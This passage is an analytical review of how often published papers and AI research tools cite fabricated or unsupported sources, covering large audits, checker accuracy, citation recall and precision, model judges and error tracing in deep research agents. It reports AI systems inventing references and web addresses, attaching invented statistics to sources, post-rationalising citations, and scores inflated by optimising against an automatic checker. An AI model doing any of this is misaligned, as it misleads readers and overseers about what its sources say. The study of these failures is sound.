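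Chimeras are hard for a program to catch because they resemble real works. İlter's program marked only five of the 13 fabrications as not found or as having a mismatched identifier. It classed the other eight as partial matches, along with hundreds of real papers whose titles were slightly wrong. Comparing authors picked out 67 references whose title resembled a real work's but whose authors differed, and only two of the nine chimeras were among them. Five others had titles so altered that the search no longer led to the real work. The remaining two looked like real papers under a variant title.

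Other researchers have run into the same problem. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a checker that flagged most of a set of confirmed fabrications that reviewers had missed in papers accepted at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The few it failed to flag each closely resembled a single real paper. Denny and colleagues found 30 fabricated references in computing-education papers. Seventeen of these attached false details to a real title. All 17 had at least some invented or misattributed authors, and seven also named at least one correct author.

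A language model could easily produce such mixtures when it writes a reference from memory, but it is not possible to tell from the references alone how they arose. İlter points out that some of the same mistakes could come from an author working from memory or from reference software filled from a faulty source. Language models seem the likelier cause in the two worst papers, because the same invented co-authors appear on more than one entry, and one paper credits two systems to authors with generic names such as "Smith, George".

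The boundary between a chimera and a careless reference also affects the measured fabrication rate. İlter does not count a reference as fabricated if it points to an identifiable work but has a wrong number, a changed title or one wrong name. *CiteAudit* is stricter and counts a reference as fake if its title, authors, venue or identifier clearly does not match. If İlter had also counted the 45 references with such faults, the total would have been 58 and the rate would have more than quadrupled to 0.64%.

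### Fabricated references in published research

Zhao and colleagues avoided judging each reference. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four repositories: arXiv, the biology preprint server bioRxiv, the social-science repository SSRN, and PubMed Central, which holds journal articles in medicine and biology. A program searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and matched 95.1% of them. A small language model then removed entries that were not academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched. The researchers extracted the remaining titles more accurately and searched again, which reduced this to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear record of the work or if several papers had cited the same title.

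Many of the references still unmatched were real, so Zhao and colleagues used the years before language models were in wide use as a baseline. The unmatched share had been fairly steady until late 2022, so they treated that level as ordinary error and counted only the excess. If 1% of a repository's references had been unmatched in 2022 and 1.4% in 2025, they would attribute 0.4 percentage points to language models. By August 2025, when their data ended, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. They estimated that 146,932 invented references entered the four repositories in 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year.

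Subtracting a baseline corrects for the kind of fault that ruined İlter's first audit. If a program garbles the same share of titles in 2021 and 2025, the error cancels out. But the method cannot identify which references are fabricated, and it counts anything else that raised the unmatched share after 2022 as an effect of language models, such as a shift towards citing reports that the indexes do not cover. Zhao and colleagues do have evidence that language models are a major cause. Papers with stronger linguistic signs of AI writing had more unmatched references, and so did research fields where such writing was more common.

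They consider their estimate conservative, mainly because their matching is lenient. It compares only titles, so a real title with invented authors counts as a match. They regard such cases as a minor omission, but more than half of the fabrications that Denny and colleagues confirmed were of this kind. An invented title that several papers have copied would also pass the Google Scholar step.

Existing safeguards remove few of these references. Zhao and colleagues found that 30,981 manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators had 4.5 times the rate of invented references found in accepted ones. But there were far fewer rejected manuscripts, so an estimated 78.8% of all invented references in submissions still passed moderation. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists and presumably rejected these papers for other faults. The researchers also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints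 that had unmatched references with their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review and editing. That percentage is uncertain because some unmatched references are real works that an editor would have no reason to remove.

A second large audit, published by Maxim Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet* in May 2026, covered 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, a release from the lead author's university, the researchers verified 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabrications in 2,810 papers. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026)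 reports that the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

In both audits, the sharpest increase came in mid-2024 or shortly after, but the estimated rates differ widely. Over the whole period, Topaz and colleagues identified about 0.004% of the references they verified as fabricated. Even in early 2026, they found only about 57 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With an average of 39 verified references per paper, that is roughly 0.015%, about one-eighteenth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central in August 2025.

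Differences in method could explain much of the gap. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two audits. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, so they never counted invented references without one. They counted a reference as fabricated only if its number led to a different work and the cited title appeared in none of the major databases. According to Practical Neurology, they measured how many of the flagged references were truly fabricated but not how many fabrications they had missed. Their total is best read as a minimum, whereas the estimate by Zhao and colleagues could be too high or too low.

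### References written by AI systems

Language models' unchecked output has contained a much higher share of fabricated citations than the published record, especially when the models cite from memory. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023) reviews six early studies in which 51% of 732 citations were fabricated. The 2025 GPT-4o study of mental health found that 19.9% were fabricated. The rate was 6% for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, presumably because the model had less training data on the last two.

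Newer models invent fewer references. Vladimir Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more"), a November 2026 article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports that Stanford researchers found the newest models almost never cite works that do not exist. Detailed rates for individual models released since mid-2026 are hard to find, so most available figures describe systems that their developers have since replaced.

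In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Delip Rao, Eric Wong and Chris Callison-Burch tested whether research assistants that search the web cite pages that never existed. They tried to open each web address that 10 systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all with web search, gave in answers to a set of research questions. If an address failed, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed the address as invented if the archive had no copy, since a copy would show that the page had once existed.

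By this measure, between 3% and 13% of the addresses were invented, depending on the system, and between 5% and 18% did not work for one reason or the other. Of the two deep research agents in the study, Google's, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave about 113 addresses per question, and 13.3% of them were apparently invented. OpenAI's gave about 41 per question, and 3.5% were apparently invented. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend addresses from several pages as it writes, and that OpenAI's may have been limited to citing pages it had visited, but they could not inspect either system to check.

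They describe their figures as lower bounds, which is doubtful. The archive does not cover the whole web, so a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as invented, which raises the estimate. Other choices lower it, such as leaving out addresses where the site blocked the automated request, nearly all of which turned out to be live.

Invented addresses are also easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that tests an address and checks the archive, and let them revise their answers. The share of addresses that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls and blocked requests. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did worse because it ran the check and then proposed the same bad addresses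 again. The test measured only whether the links worked, and a model can fix a dead link by replacing it with a less relevant page.

An audit in *BizSage* (2026) shows that a research agent can fabricate few references and still cite poorly. The paper presents an agent for business studies and compares it with others. BizSage had no fabricated references among 894, though its own developers did the checking. Of two rival systems, InternAgent-1.5 had five and EvoScientist had two. But about 40% of InternAgent-1.5's genuine references came from unrelated fields, and a checker that looks only for existence would have passed them all.

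### How well the checkers perform

Shi and colleagues tested their own checker and seven other systems on two sets of references. The first contained 3,586 real references and 2,500 fakes, which they made by altering real ones, for example by swapping a technical term in the title or adding an author. The second came from actual papers and contained 2,889 real references and 467 faulty ones. On the second set, their checker caught 444 of the faulty references, or 95%, and wrongly flagged 149 real ones, or 5%. GPTZero, a commercial service, caught 72% and wrongly flagged 47%.

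Some systems flagged very different shares of the real references in the two sets. GPT-5.2 flagged none in the artificial set but 48% in the natural one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 94% in the artificial set and 26% in the natural one. Shi and colleagues argue that their artificial fakes are realistic because GPTZero caught 72% of the fakes in each set. That comparison leaves out the real references, of which GPTZero wrongly flagged 17% in the artificial set and 47% in the natural one. One likely reason for the difference is that the real references in the artificial set came from clean bibliographic files, while those in the natural set had the abbreviations and odd formatting of published papers. An oversight experiment with planted citation errors would have the same problem, so its sound citations should be as untidy as those in real reports.

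Badalova and Mayr compared five free tools in July 2026. They checked 104 references from three documents by hand and found 33 that were fabricated or had serious errors, such as the wrong authors or a DOI that did not work. The other 71 were sound. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
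|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

For four of the tools, about half the flags were correct. HalRef flagged a slightly larger share of the sound references (75%) than of the bad ones (73%), so its flags didn't help distinguish between them. The sample is small, 26 of the 33 bad references came from one document, and HalRef was designed for papers in one conference's format, so the ranking could change with other documents. The high rate of false alarms is harder to dismiss because it appears in every tool. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to several causes, including faulty PDF extraction and gaps in the databases, both of which İlter had also encountered.

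### False alarms when fabrications are rare

Even a much better checker would produce mostly false alarms on a typical set of published papers. Suppose that a checker catches 90% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones, and that someone runs it on 10,000 references. At İlter's rate of 0.14%, 14 of them are fabricated and 9,986 are real. The checker catches about 13 of the fabrications and flags about 100 real references, so only 11% of its flags are right. If 10% of the references were fabricated, as in the output of a poor AI system, the same checker would catch 900 fabrications and flag 90 real references, and 91% of its flags would be right. In general:

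share of flags that are right = (catch rate × fabrication rate) / (catch rate × fabrication rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − fabrication rate))

Half of this checker's flags are correct when about 1.1% of references are fabricated. For half to be correct at 0.14%, it would have to flag no more than about one in 800 real references. The checker in *CiteAudit* flagged about one in 19 real references on the natural set. At İlter's rate, that checker would produce about 13 correct flags and 515 false ones per 10,000 references.

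The audits that followed up their flags by hand also found few fabrications among them. Of the 49 references that İlter's program marked as not found or mismatched, five were fabrications. Denny and colleagues investigated 464 candidates to find their 30. When fabrications are rare, an unchecked count of flags mostly measures the checker's false-alarm rate, so it is a poor measure of how common fabrication is.

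A second check on the flagged references has to draw on something different from the first to be useful, such as the paper's source file, a publisher's own website or a person who knows the field. If a second checker of the same quality made errors independent of the first one's, it would also flag about 11 of the 13 fabrications and only one of the 100 false alarms. In practice the errors are related, because a thesis that is missing from Crossref is probably missing from OpenAlex as well, and a title that the first program garbled will fail in every database.

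A checker that raises many false alarms can still save a lot of work. At five minutes per reference, checking 10,000 references by hand would take more than 800 hours, while checking the 113 or so that the hypothetical checker flagged would take about nine and a half. The reviewer would clear the false alarms but would never see the one or two fabrications that the checker passed, which would probably be chimeras.

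## Whether the source supports the claim

Checking only that a cited paper exists misses the more common problem, which is a real paper that does not support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found that at least 94% of the links in leading models' reports worked, but only 39% to 77% of citations led to a page that supported the facts in the sentence. To interpret such figures, a reader needs to know what counts as support, how the researchers counted it and how often their checker was wrong.

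### The "according to" test

The standard definition of support comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call a sentence "attributable to identified sources", or AIS, if it meets four conditions:

1. The system that wrote the sentence also identifies its sources, which can be whole documents or parts of them.
2. A reader can tell what the sentence means in its context.
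3. Spelled out in full, the sentence is a statement that makes sense by itself once the reader knows when it was written.
4. A typical reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, to "According to P, s", where P stands for the sources and s for the spelled-out statement.

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about George Harrison's first solo album with "He was 25 years old." In context, this means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. A source that gives his date of birth as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the claim, because a reader can do the subtraction. If Smith 2021 found that drug X cut relapses by 30%, the chatbot can cite it for that result, but it shouldn't write "According to Smith 2021, drug X should be first-line treatment" unless Smith recommended that.

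A sentence passes the test only if the source supports everything in it. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to fail any sentence that was misleadingly worded, lacked important context or changed even slight details. Like any check of support, the test doesn't measure the quality of the source.

The "typical reader" is an idealisation, and real readers differ. In one of the paper's examples, the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* films run for 558 minutes in total, and the source gives the lengths of three films. To accept the claim, the reader must know that those three films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim refers to the cinema versions. The study's trained annotators agreed with one another fairly well, scoring 0.69 to 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less with two experts, scoring 0.54 and 0.61 on the two tasks the experts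 checked, mostly because the experts were stricter about ambiguous cases. For example, the annotators accepted a page about "mayer" as evidence about the singer John Mayer, but the experts did not.

### Citation recall and precision

Researchers need a way to combine the verdicts on a report's many claims and citations. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark, ALCE, with two measures that are now widely used. Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support.

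Let C be the set of sources cited for a claim s, and let φ(C, s) be 1 if those sources, read together, support the claim and 0 if they do not. Then:

recall of a claim s = 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

precision of a citation c = 1 if its claim has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

A citation is irrelevant if its source does not support the claim on its own and the other cited sources support the claim without it (φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1). A report's scores are averages over all its claims and all its citations.

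Here is how this works for an invented paragraph with four claims and six citations:

| Claim | What the cited sources contain | Recall | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X cut relapses by 30%. | A reports a 30% reduction. | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Drug X costs twice as much as drug Y. | B gives the price of drug X and C the price of drug Y. | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Patients take drug X once a day. | D gives the dose. E describes how the body absorbs the drug. | 1 | 1 of 2 |
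| Drug X is safe for adults of all ages. | F found it safe for adults under 65. | 0 | 0 of 1 |

Citation recall is 3/4, or 75%, and citation precision is 4/6, or 67%. B and C support the price comparison only together, so both count. E is irrelevant because D alone is enough. F adds nothing to the score, although it supports a narrower version of the claim.

Many newer evaluations judge each citation separately, including the one in *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a widely used set of tasks for deep research agents. By that rule, only A and D would pass, and the same paragraph would score 2/6, or 33%. "Citation accuracy" figures from two papers therefore may not measure the same thing.

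A report can score well on both recall and precision and still be bad. A claim with no citation lowers recall but leaves precision unchanged, so a system can keep its precision high by citing only what is easy to support. Gao and colleagues showed that a system could score almost perfectly on both by copying the first passage it retrieved and citing it, so they scored fluency and correctness as well. The version of ChatGPT they tested had 51% recall and 50% precision on questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, and 74% recall and 73% precision on factual questions answerable from Wikipedia.

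### Entailment classifiers and model judges

Nobody can check thousands of citations by hand for every new system, so a program has to supply the verdict φ. One option is an entailment classifier, a model trained on pairs of texts to decide whether the first implies the second. Gao and colleagues used TRUE, a classifier with 11 billion parameters. Its verdicts matched people's 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision.

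Raw agreement can flatter a checker. If two raters each call 80% of citations supported, they will agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these two raters, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. TRUE's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.70 on recall and 0.53 on precision. It did worse on precision partly because it could not detect when a source supports only part of a claim.

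Gao and colleagues also found an early sign that optimising for an automatic checker can inflate its scores. They had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On the factual questions, this raised the automatic score by 8.6 points (from 75.3% to 83.9%) but the human score by only 4.6 points (from 74.7% to 79.3%). Almost half of the gain measured by the classifier therefore did not appear in the human score.

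The second option is a model judge, a general-purpose language model that receives the claim, the source and written instructions, and usually returns a verdict with a short explanation. Given the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum and a textbook page that defines it as an infinite one, a judge should mark the page as relevant but the claim as unsupported. GPT-4 reached about 85% accuracy in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), but the paper cautions that the test claims came from Microsoft's New Bing, which ran on GPT-4. *AttributionBench* (2024) concluded that the task was "still very challenging", and a version of GPT-3.5 trained for it scored only 80%. The CiteME scores that Press and colleagues published in 2024 are also out of date, and Onweller and colleagues report that a later system, CiteGuard, reached 68%, close to the human score.

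Newer judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a small OpenAI model sorted citation failures into categories with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.88 against the majority of three annotators. The judge in *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, reached 0.82 against an expert. That figure averages over several questions, including whether the cited law or case exists, which is probably the easiest to answer. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), the judge had the harder task of identifying what kind of citation error, if any, a sentence contained. It matched the final human label 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.71 between two people.

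But agreement figures don't show the direction of the errors. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *Cited but Not Verified* by the same team, examined this. The researchers took a long report on 25 unrelated topics, from calculus to penguins, and altered about 60% of its claims, for example by changing a date or swapping cause and effect. Eight model judges then assessed 624 claim-citation pairs. Their kappas for support ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, and the cheaper models did about as well as the expensive ones.

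The judges were good at catching altered claims. They rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations, such as crediting a finding to the wrong person, and nearly all outright reversals. Their main fault was rejecting citations that did support their claims, at rates from 18% to 47% depending on the judge.

Errors of that size can change a result substantially. The published scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of supported citations and accepted about 14% of unsupported ones, while GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47% and accepted about 2%. If 60% of a report's citations were supported, then at these rates GPT-5.4-mini would accept about 55% of all its citations and GPT-OSS-120B about 33%.

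These error rates come from one artificial document, in which only 18% of the citations supported their claims, and they could differ for ordinary reports. The answer key also depended partly on model judges. Six of them voted first, then a human reviewer examined their verdicts and settled the disagreements. Two of the six were among the eight judges being tested.

### Fourteen models and three checks

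*Cited but Not Verified*, published in May 2026, is the broadest comparison of models on this question. Onweller and colleagues gave 14 language models web search and a set of research questions, and asked them to write reports with links. A program split each report into sentences and matched the sentences with the links. The researchers fetched every linked page and checked whether it opened. A model then judged whether the page was relevant to the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's factual claims.

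| Model | Questions with a cited report | Links that worked | Relevant pages | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 100% | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 52% |
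| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

The three open-source models, Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B, usually failed to produce a cited report, so their other scores are based on few reports. For the other models, a working link to a relevant page was almost no evidence that the page supported the sentence citing it. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of its pages were relevant, but fewer than half supported the facts they were cited for. A reader who clicked on a few links and skimmed the pages would be falsely reassured.

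Onweller and colleagues then varied the limit on tool calls for two of the models from 2 to 150. A tool call is a single use of a tool such as web search. As the limit rose, the share of citations with supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model that has collected more pages is more likely to mix up which page a fact came from.

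That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out others. A model that has searched more may also write more specific claims, which are harder to support, or combine several pages in one sentence. Support for GPT-5.4's claims also fell unevenly, by 33 points between 2 and 10 tool calls, 9 between 10 and 100, and 21 between 100 and 150.

The samples may have been small too. The paper gives no sample sizes for the search experiment, but Claude Opus 4.6's scores at 10 tool calls, 92.3% for links and 74.4% for support, match 36 and 29 citations out of 39. With 40 citations, the margin of error on a score near 60% is about 15 points either way. The main comparison reportedly used 130 questions, but success rates of 83.3% and 16.7% are both impossible with 130 questions and possible with 30.

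### Did the judge read enough of each page?

The judge that assessed relevance received only the first 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words) of each page. Onweller and colleagues do not say whether the judge that assessed support had the same limit. If it did, it would have missed any fact further down the page. The opening of a page usually shows its topic, so such a limit would produce high relevance and low support, which is the pattern they found. It could also explain some of the decline with more searching, if longer searches turned up longer documents.

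The support judge gave a score of 0 whenever the facts were contradicted, absent or uncertain. Scoring absent facts as unsupported follows the "according to" test. But the researchers call the resulting measure "factual accuracy", which is wrong because a true sentence scores 0 if its link is unhelpful or the judge is unsure about it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 49% therefore does not mean that half of what it wrote was false.

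The judge may also have been too strict. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they do not report how often they agreed with it. It accepted 77% of Claude Opus 4.5's citations, so if it treated all models alike and rarely accepted bad citations, it can hardly have rejected more than about 23% of supported ones. Even at that limit, GPT-5 Mini's rate would rise only from 39% to about 51% (0.39/0.77), so the large differences between models are probably real. The absolute rates are much less certain, and Claude Opus 4.5's could be considerably higher than 77%.

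### Why other benchmarks give higher scores

Agents often do much better on *DeepResearch Bench*, from which Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), for example, reports a citation accuracy of 90.5% for its agent by that benchmark's measure. Both evaluations judge each citation separately, so the difference must have another cause.

The evaluations test different kinds of systems. *A Tale of Two Graphs* describes a specialised agent, while *Cited but Not Verified* tested general models with a search tool. The evaluations also match claims to links differently. In *DeepResearch Bench*, a language model extracts statements along with the links cited for them. In *Cited but Not Verified*, a program applies a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. Suppose a paragraph has three sentences and one link at the end, and the linked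 page supports only the last sentence. A language model might extract one statement and score the paragraph 100%, while the program would count three and score it 33%.

A checker also cannot always open the cited page. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) found that academic publishers, government agencies and companies often blocked the page reader in *DeepResearch Bench*. Scores that leave out those pages cover only the citations that are easiest to check.

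A larger reason may be that "citation accuracy" covers only statements that have a citation. Hirsch and colleagues measured recall and precision for the agent AI-Q on 50 of the benchmark's questions. Its precision was 88% but its recall was 65%, because recall also counts sentences that need a citation and have none. The same reports can therefore look good or mediocre depending on which figure a paper puts in its abstract. We will not know how much each of these differences matters until somebody applies both procedures to the same reports.

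### Where the errors enter

AI research tools can still make unsupported claims when they retrieve sources, though developers have often presented retrieval as a cure. In an early test, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues examined tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search legal databases before they answer. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, and found that the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The databases contained genuine cases, so the errors came from which cases the tools retrieved and what they wrote about them.

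Deep research agents have more steps at which this can happen. Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors in AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the top three open-source systems on *DeepResearch Bench* in May 2026. In each system, searchers extract or summarise what they find, researchers write notes from that material, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Citation recall in the final reports on 20 questions was 59% for AI-Q, 29% for MS-Agent and 7% for TrajectoryKit.

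To find out where a faulty sentence came from, the researchers started with the final report and worked backwards. At each step, a model judge compared the agent's sentence with the material that the agent had received. It looked for four kinds of error:

- **Hallucination:** nothing in the material fully supports the sentence.
- **Uncited input:** the sentence is faithful to the material, but that material had no citation.
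- **Uncited output:** the material had a citation, but the agent dropped it.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some of the citations that the sentence needs and lost others.

If the judge found no error, it moved on to the agent that had supplied the material, and so on until it reached an error or an original document.

Agents made few mistakes when they worked on one document at a time. Only 4% of the extracts that AI-Q's searcher copied from single pages were faulty, as were only 1% of the sentences in MS-Agent's summaries of single pages. But when AI-Q's searcher summarised all the results of a query together, 62% of the sentences had an error. AI-Q's researcher combined still more material, and 71% of its sentences had an error. Agents seem to have trouble keeping track of which fact came from which source when they merge sources.

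Most errors in the final reports nevertheless began with the orchestrator (85% in AI-Q, 53% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit). This is partly because the orchestrator handles every sentence, while many of the researcher's bad sentences never reach the report. The method also raises the orchestrator's share, because it searches backwards and stops at the first error it finds. If the orchestrator mishandles a note that was already faulty, the error is attributed entirely to the orchestrator.

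The kinds of error differed a great deal between systems. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small open model, 95% of the errors in final reports were hallucinations, and the orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a source that did not contain it. In MS-Agent, only about 11% were hallucinations. Its reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of the original pages, which makes a claim impossible to check but not necessarily wrong. Low recall can therefore result from hallucination or from poor record-keeping, and an overseer would want to respond very differently to the two.

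When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes, its recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and its precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations raised recall by about as much. The standard errors on recall were 3 to 4 points, so the true gains in recall could be smaller or larger.

### How often human authors misquote their sources

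People also cite sources that do not support their claims, so we should not expect an AI research assistant to be perfect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 quotations in medical publications with their sources. A "quotation" here is any claim with a reference, even if it does not repeat the source's words. The paper estimates that 16.9% of quotations are wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%).

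About half of these, or 8.0% of all quotations, were major errors, in which the source did not support the claim at all. One article stated that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory, and cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. Minor errors were small inaccuracies, such as writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Error rates varied widely between studies, but Baethge and Jergas found no sign of improvement since the 1980s.

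Their earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the total at 25.4%. Many studies had reported the number of references they checked instead of the number of quotations, which is larger because authors often cite a work more than once. When Jergas and Baethge corrected for this in the older studies, the estimate fell to 17.0%, so the drop between the two reviews does not mean that authors became more careful.

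Onweller and colleagues found that 23% to 61% of leading models' citations were unsupported, but this is only roughly comparable with the 16.9% for medical articles. People checked the medical citations against the sources and could recognise a supported claim in unfamiliar words, while a model judged the AI citations and may have rejected many good ones. The medical figure, however, includes "secondary quotations", which cite a review article for a finding that the review took from somewhere else, and most of those would pass the "according to" test. GPT-5 Mini's citations are almost certainly worse than those of medical authors, since even the generous correction above leaves about half of them unsupported. The evidence doesn't show whether Claude Opus 4.5's are also worse. A fair test would give the same checkers a mixture of human and AI-written articles without telling them which was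 which.

Human writing can also score poorly for reasons that have little to do with carelessness. When Rashkin and colleagues applied their test to news summaries, 54% of the highlights journalists had written for their own articles passed, while a system that copied sentences from the articles scored 99%. The easiest way to get a high support score is to stay close to the source's wording, but readers of a research report don't always want that.

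### Partial support, combined sources and disputed passages

Some citations are hard to judge however good the checker is, most often because the source supports only part of the sentence. If a sentence makes three claims and the source supports two, a strict rule scores the sentence 0, while a checker that splits it into separate claims would give it 2/3. Some benchmarks are more lenient. *LegalCiteTrust* gives a claim with a "minor omission" the same score as one that is fully consistent with its source. Splitting sentences is usually better because it shows which part failed, but the score then depends on how finely the checker divides the text.

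Judging each citation separately can reject a claim that several sources support only in combination. The price comparison in the table above fails this way, although B and C together establish it. *A Tale of Two Graphs* criticizes *DeepResearch Bench* for this, and the criticism applies equally to *Cited but Not Verified*. Reading the sources together avoids the problem but can let through conclusions that the sources don't justify even in combination. Suppose one trial found that drug X cut relapses by 30% compared with a placebo, and another found that drug Y cut them by 20%. A checker might accept that drug X works better than drug Y, but neither trial compared the two drugs, and the second may have enrolled sicker patients.

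Dropped qualifications matter more, because they make a finding seem broader than it is. For example, a report may omit that a finding applies only "in adults under 65" or "in mice". Every fact in the report's sentence still appears in the source, so a checker that looks for matching facts may pass it, although it would fail under Rashkin and colleagues' rule about missing context. People apply that rule unevenly. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted, out of 102. The researchers attribute this to the model being stricter about overstatement. It is not obvious that the annotator was right, but the usual practice of scoring judges against human labels counts all 12 as the model's mistakes.

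Checkers also have trouble telling a source that contradicts a claim from one that does not mention it. *LLMpedia* (2026) reports a test on 99 claims, selected so that a model judge had called 33 supported, 33 refuted and 33 undecided. A human expert called only 24 of the 99 refuted. The distinction does not affect citation recall, but it matters to a reader because a claim the source does not mention needs a better source, while a contradicted claim has to be removed from the report.

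The hardest passages to check are those on which competent readers disagree. Suppose a trial found 12% fewer relapses on drug X, with a confidence interval from 30% fewer to 6% more, and a report cites it for the claim that "drug X slightly reduces relapses". Two specialists could read the paper correctly and still disagree about the citation. One would accept the claim because the trial recorded a reduction, while the other would reject it because the result is compatible with no effect. The published agreement figures probably understate how often such disagreements occur in research, because many of them come from news stories and encyclopedia articles. Rashkin and colleagues even let their annotators set aside any source that required expert knowledge to understand.

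Model judges offer little help with contested cases. Leung and colleagues used six model judges, which did not all agree on 115 support decisions. On those decisions, individual judges matched the human reviewer's final verdict only 43% to 67% of the time. A majority vote would give each case a label but hide the disagreement. Rashkin and colleagues suggest separating unanimous cases from ambiguous ones. In an oversight experiment, that would mean scoring overseers mainly on citations where experts agree, because an overseer who sides with two experts against three has not clearly made a mistake.

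## Whether the system relied on the source it cites

A citation can lead to a real page that fully supports the claim and still give a false impression of where the claim came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a question about the capital of Germany. A model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then looked for a document that agreed. The paper calls the second case post-rationalisation.

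They call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the model relied on the document, meaning that the document causally affected the statement.

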